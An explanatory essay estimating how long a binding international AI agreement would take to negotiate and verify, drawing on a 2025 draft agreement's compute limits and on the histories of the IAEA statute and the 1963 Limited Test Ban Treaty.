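# How long a binding international AI agreement would take to negotiate, judged by arms control precedents

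## What has to be negotiated, and when the clock starts and stops

A binding international AI agreement would commit states to limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and let other states verify compliance. No government has signed one. Proponents usually point to arms control, because rival powers have restricted dangerous technologies together before. That history is also the best evidence of how long a binding AI agreement would take, and it bears on whether a pause in AI development would help governments reach one.

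A pause is a halt or cap on developing AI beyond the current frontier. Companies can adopt one voluntarily, a legislature can impose one, or states can agree on one. "Moratorium" is a looser term for any temporary halt to an activity, and governments often declare one without a treaty. How much time a pause provides depends on who joins it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China halted together without enforcement elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

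Their own proposal is a halt that could last decades, which makes the word "pause" ambiguous. It can mean a halt while governments negotiate a treaty, or the halt that the treaty itself would impose. The two overlap, because states that distrust each other need some agreement even to pause while they negotiate.

### The stages of a treaty

A treaty usually begins as one government's proposal, sometimes years before serious discussion begins. Formal talks end when the negotiating states adopt a text, which their representatives then sign. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that signing a treaty that requires ratification does not yet bind a state, although the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The time between signature and ratification lets governments win approval at home and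 pass any laws the treaty requires. In the United States, approval takes a resolution backed by two-thirds of the senators present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026).

A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force, and the parties set the conditions for this themselves. Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications. Some also require ratification by particular states, or add a waiting period. These conditions can hold up a finished text for many years. Negotiators completed a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but it was still not in force seven years later (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). States in a hurry can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime.

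The next stage is working verification, when parties can check that others comply. This stage has no formal name in treaty law and may come well after entry into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites.

How long a treaty took to negotiate depends on which stages one counts. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in ten days of final talks, eight years after the first Soviet proposal. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a State Department account, credits the earlier years of discussion with narrowing the disagreements, so the ten days are a poor guide to how long a treaty takes without such groundwork.

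For the argument about a pause, the most useful measure is the time from the start of formal talks until verification is working. Earlier time can be left out because proposals for an AI treaty already exist. The time after signature counts because a pause that expired when the treaty was signed would end before any binding limits took effect or inspections began.

### Treaties, executive agreements, framework conventions and agencies

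Legal form affects the timing too. In international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "convention" or "protocol" can be just as binding. In US law, the word covers only agreements that the president ratifies after a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Scholars have found that treaties in this sense make up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the World War II era (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Presidents can instead conclude executive agreements, which rest on some other domestic authority, such as an earlier treaty or an act of Congress (Brookings, *Types of International Agreements*, 2020).

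An executive agreement is attractive because it would avoid the two-thirds Senate vote, but the president is not entirely free to choose one. The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section, reproduced in full by FindLaw, forbids action under an act of Congress that would oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. It is arguable whether a cap on training commercial AI models counts as a limit on armaments. If the cap also covered military data centres, senators would have a stronger case for insisting on a say.

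Under a framework convention, states first accept general duties, and later protocols add specific limits. The United Nations guide describes this as a simpler and faster way to make treaties and gives the ozone agreements as its example, with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Timing only the protocol gives two years and leaves out the talks that produced the convention.

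States can also make an interim agreement, a time-limited deal that freezes or limits an activity while they negotiate a fuller treaty. The least formal kind, which diplomats call a modus vivendi, never requires ratification.

An international agency needs a founding treaty, called a statute, which sets out its powers, organs and budget but need not limit anybody's weapons. Governments agreed the IAEA's statute in 1956, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, could hand inspection to a body that already had staff and procedures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI has no such body and that a treaty would have to create one. AI negotiators would therefore be trying to set up an agency and agree on limits at the same time, work that nuclear negotiators spread over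 more than a decade.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Their paper includes a full draft agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary. The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Experts disagree about how likely that danger is. The draft is still a useful list of what has to be negotiated, because even an agreement with much looser limits would need thresholds, a count of chips, inspectors and a body to employ them.

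The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Computation used in training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
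| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The ceiling is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second limit would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. This would make it hard for the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster to approach the ban in secret. Sixteen H100s at half their theoretical speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach the reporting threshold in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the ban.

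That arithmetic holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold that was right at the start of four years of talks would have to fall to about one-eightieth of its original level by the end to cover models of the same capability. For this reason, they would restrict research as well as computing power, including research on more efficient training algorithms, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and better AI chips.

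#### How states would check compliance

Verification starts with the chips, since they are expensive physical objects made in a small number of factories. Within 120 days of entry into force, each state would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. Inspectors could then use cameras, readings of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computing jobs to tell whether chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. The draft also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected hidden sites. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours and could carry out at most 20 of these a year in any one state. To check the research restrictions, officials would interview scientists, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Intelligence services and whistleblowers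 would provide further information, and states would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

Some parts of this system could work much sooner than others. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but they concede that moving smaller clusters might require new buildings, which could be hard to do within the 120-day deadline. Drawing on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, Scher and colleagues estimate that chips that can securely report their own use would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be physically present. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that verifying the research ban was one of the plan's weak points and that finding small data centres might or might not be feasible.

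The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep running, a judgement Scher and colleagues made in August 2025. They warned that once AI systems can do much of AI research, an agreement would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them. That would require more intrusive inspection and presumably make the negotiation harder.

#### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a director-general would coordinate inspections, maintain the list of approved training methods and propose changes to the thresholds. The director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

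The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site would instead have created an International Superintelligence Agency. Its council had 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and took most decisions by majority. Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council by its flexibility, since fewer states have to agree to a change. It would probably also shorten the first negotiation, but every government outside it would be joining rules on which it had no vote, and some have the economic or military weight to refuse.

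#### What the draft leaves open

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and leave much of the technical content to unwritten annexes. The missing pieces include a precise definition of an AI chip, a full list of chip-making equipment, the procedure for monitoring a training run and the methods for watching chip factories. They defend this by citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its separate inspection agreements. The precedent is fair, but it means that countries could sign the main text quickly and still have the most technical bargaining ahead of them.

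Working from this draft or a rival one, negotiators would have to settle at least these points:

- Where the thresholds lie, and who may move them. The MIRI team's own line for unmonitored clusters went from eight H100s in Scher's August talk to 16 in the November text.
- Who sits on the governing body, how it votes and who pays. Under the draft, only council members pay.
- Whether a state can block an inspection of its own territory. As drafted, a challenge inspection needs consensus on the council, so the United States and China each could.
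- How far inspectors may go inside military and intelligence data centres. The draft allows gentler methods at sensitive sites, and its commentary admits that others may find this unfair.
- Which research to prohibit, and where the line runs between a medical or industrial application and a general advance.
- How to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement by which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
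- What states may do to violators and to countries that stay out. The draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities.
- How a state may leave, and when the limits end. A departing state would give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The conditions for lifting the whole regime are only sketched.
- Which states must ratify before the agreement enters into force. None of the fifteen articles contains a rule on this.

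Governments need not settle all of this in one document. Scher and colleagues expect several separate agreements. They outline a hypothetical path with six stages, beginning with a joint US–Chinese declaration and voluntary exchanges of information. Talks on the binding limits start only in the third stage, alongside trials of the verification methods, and the agreement takes effect in the fourth. They give no dates for the stages.

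## The International Atomic Energy Agency, from the Baruch Plan to the first inspections

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an obvious model for an international AI agency. According to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*, it took "only four years of negotiations" to create. Those negotiations followed a failed attempt at much stronger control, and when they ended the agency still had no working rules for inspection.

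### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to eliminate nuclear weapons and confine nuclear energy to peaceful uses. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, had a proposal ready by June. It was based on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power scheme. They concluded that inspectors could not adequately police nuclear industries under national control, so an international authority should own or operate every plant that produced fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium used in bombs. The United States proposed to stop making bombs and destroy those it had once this authority was working.

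The original report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the commission, added sanctions that the authority could impose and no great power could veto.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer within a week, proposing a convention that would outlaw nuclear weapons and require the destruction of all existing ones within three months of entry into force. The commission would turn to controls only afterwards. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked, while Gromyko's would have made it give them up before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

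David Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), doubts that Stalin would ever have accepted such a transfer of power to an international body. Fischer, who later helped negotiate the IAEA's statute, points out that in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb and had no intention of stopping it. Congress made matters worse in July 1946 by passing the McMahon Act, which barred the exchange of even industrial nuclear information until effective safeguards existed.

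The Baruch Plan failed only partly because states were reluctant to give up sovereignty, the explanation given in *Cold War to Code War* by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed reporting and inspection of national nuclear programmes, including its own and the American one, but the United States and its allies judged the controls too weak and refused. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but support for the principle did not settle who would disarm first.

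The commission held about 200 sessions without result, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. By 1953, Fischer writes, American officials and their allies thought it too late to verify disarmament, since either side might have hidden weapons or fissile material. Verified disarmament had been at least technically possible in 1946, but the delay had ruled it out.

### Eisenhower's smaller proposal

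Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died in March. On 8 December Eisenhower gave the General Assembly a more modest plan, which became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries with fissile material would donate some of it to a new agency, which would store it and hand it out for electricity, medicine and farming. Over time the donations were supposed to shrink the stocks available for bombs. Eisenhower saw it as a great virtue that the plan could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection.

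The United States first tried to negotiate only with the Soviet Union. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account written for the 1956 conference on the statute, describes the notes they exchanged. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, sent the first on 11 January 1954. The Soviet government replied that meetings on the agency should alternate with meetings on a ban on using nuclear weapons. In March Dulles sent an outline of the agency. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected in April that the donations would be too small to affect anyone's arsenal, and that nuclear power stations would produce more bomb material as a by-product.

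Molotov's second objection was sound. Fischer quotes the American diplomat Gerard Smith, who had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets asked how the Americans would stop the material from spreading, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead with the agency with or without Soviet participation. Dulles announced this plan to the General Assembly in September and hoped the agency could start work the following year. In November the Soviet government dropped its demand that a pledge not to use nuclear weapons come first, but it still did not join.

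### Eight states, then twelve

The United States turned first to Britain and Canada, then added France and four uranium producers: Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. Britain supplied a draft statute in December 1954, and the eight countries began work on a joint text in Washington early in 1955. On 22 August they sent the text to 84 governments.

The eight negotiating countries moved quickly partly because they left out the hard questions. Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator, wanted a broad framework and expected the agency to work out the details later. The draft allowed for some inspection in general terms but did not list it among the agency's functions. The eight also planned to bring the statute into force with only eight ratifications and let other countries join afterwards.

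On 18 July 1955, with that draft almost finished, the Soviet Union agreed to take part and offered 50 kilograms of fissile material. American persistence probably helped. The agency was going to be created with or without the Soviet Union, and staying out would have left the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy around the world. Relations were also improving, and the leaders of the great powers met in Geneva that July. In August some 1,500 delegates attended a scientific conference there that raised hopes of cheap nuclear power almost everywhere. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered.

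The tactic suited an agency that offered its members uranium, reactors and influence, because a country that stayed out would forgo all three. A treaty that mainly imposed limits would give a rival a reason to stay out, since it would keep its freedom of action by doing so.

In October the Soviet government accepted the draft as a basis for talks, with amendments, and proposed a meeting of experts. The State Department then sent its own invitations so that the Soviet Union would not take the initiative. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the group, bringing it to twelve. Many other governments complained in the General Assembly that they had no real say in the text, and the sponsors promised them a full conference. These concessions added roughly a year to the timetable, but they brought in the main rival and much of the developing world.

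### The fight over safeguards

The twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. The American delegation brought a far more detailed article on safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to show that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The article allowed the agency to examine reactor designs, require records and reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". The agency could also require a country to deposit with it any plutonium its reactors did not need. These powers applied only where the agency had provided or arranged the help, or where the countries involved asked for safeguards.

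India led the opposition. The head of the American delegation, James Wadsworth (1956), in *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*, listed three Indian reservations:

- The agency's right to enforce safeguards should come from its agreement with each recipient and not from the statute. Wadsworth thought this would weaken the agency's hand in negotiating those agreements.
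- Recipients should not have to account for natural uranium. India planned to use it in a reactor of its own, and argued that the rule favoured countries with uranium deposits.
- Each country should have the right to store its own by-product plutonium, as long as it kept accounts.

These points reflected a complaint that the safeguards were unfair, because countries that already had a nuclear industry would never need the agency's help and so would never face its inspectors. India also objected that safeguards would carry over to each new generation of nuclear material, so a country that took help once might never be free of them. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, shared India's objection on natural uranium. The United States, Britain and Canada conceded little, but India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those relevant to the particular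 project.

Wadsworth found the membership of the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, harder to settle than safeguards. The talks adjourned in March for private consultations until India proposed a formula that combined technical standing with regional balance. Wadsworth calculated that at least 13 of the 23 governors would side with the United States on important questions.

The twelve adopted the text unanimously, though four entered reservations. Wadsworth told Dulles that they agreed partly because joining would commit a state only to paying a small share of the administrative budget. A member would not have to supply fissile material or accept any inspection.

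The full conference opened in New York on 20 September 1956 with 82 states. Several developing countries likened the safeguards to neo-colonialism. The Indian delegate, Homi Bhabha, warned that the plutonium rule would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they helped. France and Switzerland found a compromise on the rule. Delegates adopted about half of the amendments that came to a vote, according to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), but the Washington text survived largely intact.

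Thailand, apparently prompted by the United States, proposed adding a clause that would let a state ask the agency to inspect any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates wondered what government would ask to be inspected, and the drafters did not bother to provide for the cost. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The conference approved the statute on 23 October 1956, and 70 states signed it three days later. It entered into force nine months after that, on 29 July 1957, when 26 states had ratified it. This was quick, surely in part because the statute placed only small obligations on states.

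### An agency without inspectors

The fuel bank, Eisenhower's central idea, failed almost completely. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but only tiny amounts reached Vienna. Countries found it easier to buy directly from suppliers, and members of Congress preferred to choose the customers themselves. By the end of 1959, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

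This undermined inspection too, because the agency's right to inspect depended largely on its role as a supplier. In 1958 the United States also agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear community of six Western European countries, inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the American who ran the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower without success. The decision kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. Fischer argues that it also lost the agency Soviet support, because the Soviet Union wanted West Germany's nuclear industry watched more than any other country's, and West Germany was a Euratom member.

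The agency spent its first years mainly on fellowships, training, scientific exchange and the use of radioisotopes in medicine and agriculture. The board held 25 meetings about whether to hire the first safeguards staff. In June 1958 it rejected, by 17 votes to 6, a Soviet-backed Indian proposal to postpone setting up a safeguards division.

Canada and Japan tried to break the deadlock with a real case. Canada in effect donated natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and in January 1959 the board approved safeguards for that reactor alone. Writing new rules for every transfer was impractical, so the secretariat drafted a general system. The board approved it on 31 January 1961 for reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal output, mainly research reactors.

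Rules for the inspectors followed in June 1961. A government could refuse any individual inspector and dictate the inspector's route. It would normally receive at least a week's notice, with the inspector's name and a list of what the inspector would examine. Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement would allow only 24 hours for a challenge inspection. The IAEA made its first inspection in 1962, when it checked the design of a Norwegian research reactor that ran at almost no power.

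The Soviet Union changed its position in June 1963, when its governor, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer mentions the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but considers worry about West Germany the underlying cause. In February 1964 the board extended the rules to reactors of any size and set up a working group to rewrite the whole system. The group finished within a year, and the General Conference unanimously endorsed the new system in September 1965.

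### What "four years" measures

| Event | Date | Time since Eisenhower's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-nation drafting begins | Early 1955 | Just over 1 year |
| Conference approves the statute | 23 October 1956 | 2 years 10 months |
| Statute enters into force | 29 July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| Board approves safeguards for one Japanese reactor | January 1959 | 5 years 1 month |
| Board approves the first general safeguards system | 31 January 1961 | 7 years 2 months |
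| First inspection, in Norway | 1962 | Over 8 years |
| General Conference endorses the second system | September 1965 | 11 years 9 months |

Four years is therefore a fair figure for founding an organisation, from a president's speech to a statute in force. But the statute did not limit anyone's weapons, and the figure leaves out the failed negotiations of 1946 to 1948, which taught governments what not to attempt. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, starts from when the idea of international control first arose, so the statute took more than ten years by his count.

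The IAEA took at least seven years to get from the start of formal talks to working verification, the measure that matters most for a pause. That is the time from the eight-nation drafting in early 1955 to the Norwegian visit, which was a very modest test. It took about ten years to reach the system of 1965.

These figures probably exaggerate how long inspection rules take to write. Few countries had reactors worth inspecting in the late 1950s, and American inspectors already covered many of those that the United States had supplied. Most of the delay was political, and once both superpowers wanted a better system, the working group needed only a year to write one. An AI agency could move at that pace if the United States and China both wanted inspection from the start, but the nuclear powers took until 1963 to reach that point.

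### What an "IAEA for AI" would inherit

The phrase "IAEA for AI" brings to mind today's inspectorate. Hibbs (2017) explains in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* that the agency's binding powers come chiefly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than from its 1956 statute. If governments copied only the statute, they would get a body that helps its members use AI and inspects what it has supplied. They could perhaps agree on that in about four years, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the data centres where American and Chinese companies train frontier models.

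The early IAEA did not inspect the leading powers either. In the late 1950s nobody seriously proposed applying its safeguards in the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain, although the United States later volunteered four reactors as test sites. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspections inside the two leading AI powers. In that respect their plan is closer to the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA, though it gives both powers the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

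An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would also have to both promote AI and control it. American officials recognised in 1956 that every success in spreading nuclear technology made it harder to keep that technology out of weapons. They carried on because they expected less careful suppliers to provide it if the United States did not. An AI agency that offered computing power in exchange for inspection would face the same difficulty, and it would lose its leverage over any country that could buy chips elsewhere.

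Founding a weak agency early may still be worthwhile. By mid-1964, well before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors. Thailand's clause shows that a power nobody expects to use can matter later. However, Hibbs finds that the agency's authority over safeguards and safety grew most after dramatic events, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and the Chernobyl accident. Governments that founded a weak AI agency in the hope of strengthening it later could not predict when such an event would occur.

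## The nuclear test ban of 1963 and other agreements made after a crisis

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is the best-known arms control agreement to follow a crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963, about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They had been negotiating for years, and none of them tested nuclear weapons for almost three of those years. The case is therefore relevant to whether a pause in AI development would give diplomats the time they need, and whether a bad enough scare would make them hurry.

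### The first proposals

In early 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. The blast was equal to 15 million tonnes of TNT, nearly twice what the bomb's designers had expected, and fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. By May President Eisenhower was considering a moratorium on testing, partly for appearances. He told the National Security Council that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot", according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, wanted to keep testing, and Eisenhower did not overrule it.

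The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955 as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese regard the proposal as propaganda, since the United States was not going to give up its bases in Europe. By 1957 both governments were more serious. At talks in London that year, Soviet delegates offered a moratorium on testing of two or three years and agreed to monitoring posts on Soviet soil. Eisenhower also endorsed a ban, but only alongside a halt to the production of bomb material. According to a chronology Time printed in 1963, the United States and Britain tied a test ban to wider disarmament until March 1959. The two sides had taken almost four years to treat testing as a separate subject for negotiation.

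### The conference of experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick and went ahead with his tests. He also asked for a meeting of scientists to find out whether anyone could police a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that the question was political, not scientific, but he agreed to the meeting in May.

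Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and the oceans, which can be detected by their sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. Deep underground tests were harder to identify because they produce only seismic waves, as earthquakes do. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the scientists had to extrapolate from a single underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons).

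The number of monitoring posts depended on how small an explosion they had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90 percent of underground explosions down to one kiloton. The final report recommended 170, a compromise that Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, credit to William Penney, the head of the British delegation. The experts expected this network to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

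The report did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection when the instruments could not distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. It was still enough for Eisenhower, who offered the next day to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when formal talks would begin.

### Thirty-four months without tests

All three powers used the intervening weeks to test as much as they could. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the moratorium was supposed to begin. Eisenhower let those two pass. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) recounts that he thought the rush had produced "more testing than thinking". Any pause with an announced starting date creates an incentive to rush, and AI companies would have the same reason to bring forward their largest training runs.

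The moratorium then held until September 1961, although it rested only on parallel declarations. The United States extended its promise to the end of 1959, then declared itself free to resume testing but held off. McDonnell gives three reasons why the arrangement worked at first: American experts could not agree on which side it favoured, both governments hoped for a permanent ban, and cheating looked difficult.

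The talks first ran into doubts about whether cheating could be detected. In January 1959 the American delegation told its Soviet counterpart that, according to data from the previous autumn's underground tests, the smallest test that could be reliably identified was about 20 kilotons, not five. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, perhaps weakening the signal by a factor of 300. The Soviet delegates were furious and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade one.

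Scientists met again at the end of 1959 to review the new data, but this time could not agree. Barth finds that they divided along national lines over the instruments, the statistics and even which measurements to count. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

The American estimates were much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, it was clear that the true number was about zero. The Air Force's analysis was so secret that finding the mistake took several years. The moratorium may have made the mistake harder to correct, because more underground explosions would have supplied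 better data. The United States planned some for research, but the governments could not agree on how to stop them from doubling as weapons tests.

Both sides began using the talks to avoid blame for failure. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, told a White House meeting that the Soviet Union would not sign anything acceptable and that American tactics should now aim to avoid responsibility for the failure. McDonnell treats this change of purpose on both sides as one of the main reasons the moratorium collapsed.

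### Twenty inspections or three

Even so, the two sides came close in the spring of 1960. The United States proposed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which seismographs could not reliably identify. The Soviet Union accepted, provided that small tests also stopped temporarily while scientists from both sides worked on detection. Eisenhower agreed to hold off for a year. The two sides still had to settle, at a summit in Paris in May, how long the halt on small tests would last and how many inspections each country would have to allow.

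On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the Paris summit collapsed. Agreement there was far from certain anyway, although the incident is usually blamed for the lost treaty. The Soviet delegation did not name a number of inspections until July, when it offered three a year. The Americans wanted about 20, enough to check a fifth of the suspicious events they expected in the Soviet Union.

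| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1958 | Inspect every suspicious event that instruments cannot identify | Decide case by case, with a veto |
| July 1960 | About 20 a year | 3, with no veto |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Issue dropped | None |

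The dispute over the number of inspections reflected a deeper conflict. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies and admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He had some grounds for suspicion, because Eisenhower saw inspection as a way to get qualified observers into a closed society. American presidents also had to satisfy the Senate. James Goodby, who worked on the American proposals, recalled in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats, that most of his colleagues doubted the Senate would ratify a treaty with only three inspections.

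John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and kept the talks going, but he faced growing pressure to resume testing from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the weapons laboratories. According to the JFK Library, a Gallup poll that July found the public in favour by two to one. A panel of scientists told Kennedy that there was no urgent technical need to test, but in early August, with a crisis building over West Berlin, he said that the United States should resume "fairly soon". Khrushchev's generals were pressing him too, and the Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including one of a 50-megaton device. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, a record.

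Two days after the first Soviet explosion, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban atmospheric tests without inspection. Khrushchev refused. In November the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and an open-ended, uninspected halt to underground tests, but the Western powers refused. The Geneva conference broke up in January 1962 after 353 meetings.

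The 34-month pause in testing failed to produce a treaty, but the two sides made some progress during it. The Soviet side gave up its veto over inspections for a while, and the two governments agreed on most of a partial ban. American spending on pure seismology rose from about $700,000 a year to roughly the $18 million that a government panel had recommended. By mid-1962 that research had shown that small earthquakes were rarer in the Soviet Union than American experts had thought, so the United States asked for fewer inspections. By then both sides had been testing again for months. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and this gave the Soviet delegation a new complaint.

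### From the missile crisis to Moscow

Early in 1962 Goodby decided that a full ban was probably unachievable. That summer he and Thomas Pickering, another American diplomat, wrote most of a limited treaty, going through five drafts with the British before the Pentagon saw it. On 27 August the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties, one comprehensive and one limited, but it rejected both.

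Two months later, American aircraft found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Both leaders mentioned arms control in the messages that ended the crisis. In December, Khrushchev wrote that he would again accept two or three inspections. He believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had offered two to four, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which covers arms control documents from the Kennedy years.

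Talks in New York in January 1963 ended without agreement. Kennedy had privately authorised his delegation to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three. Goodby and his colleagues then asked what inspectors would be allowed to do on site, hoping that generous access would make a low number easier to defend in the Senate. The Soviet side refused to discuss access until the Americans accepted three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

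Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev kept writing to each other in secret and agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow. In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy called for an end to Cold War hostility and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev praised the speech warmly. On 2 July, speaking in East Berlin, he endorsed the limited ban he had rejected for years.

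The talks opened on 15 July, with Averell Harriman as Kennedy's envoy and Lord Hailsham representing Britain. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* describes the first meeting, which lasted three hours and twenty minutes. Khrushchev announced at the start that he would not accept even one inspection. When Harriman assured him that inspectors would not spy, he compared them to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Both envoys said they preferred a full ban but were ready to discuss a limited one, and the two sides settled the principle of a limited ban that afternoon.

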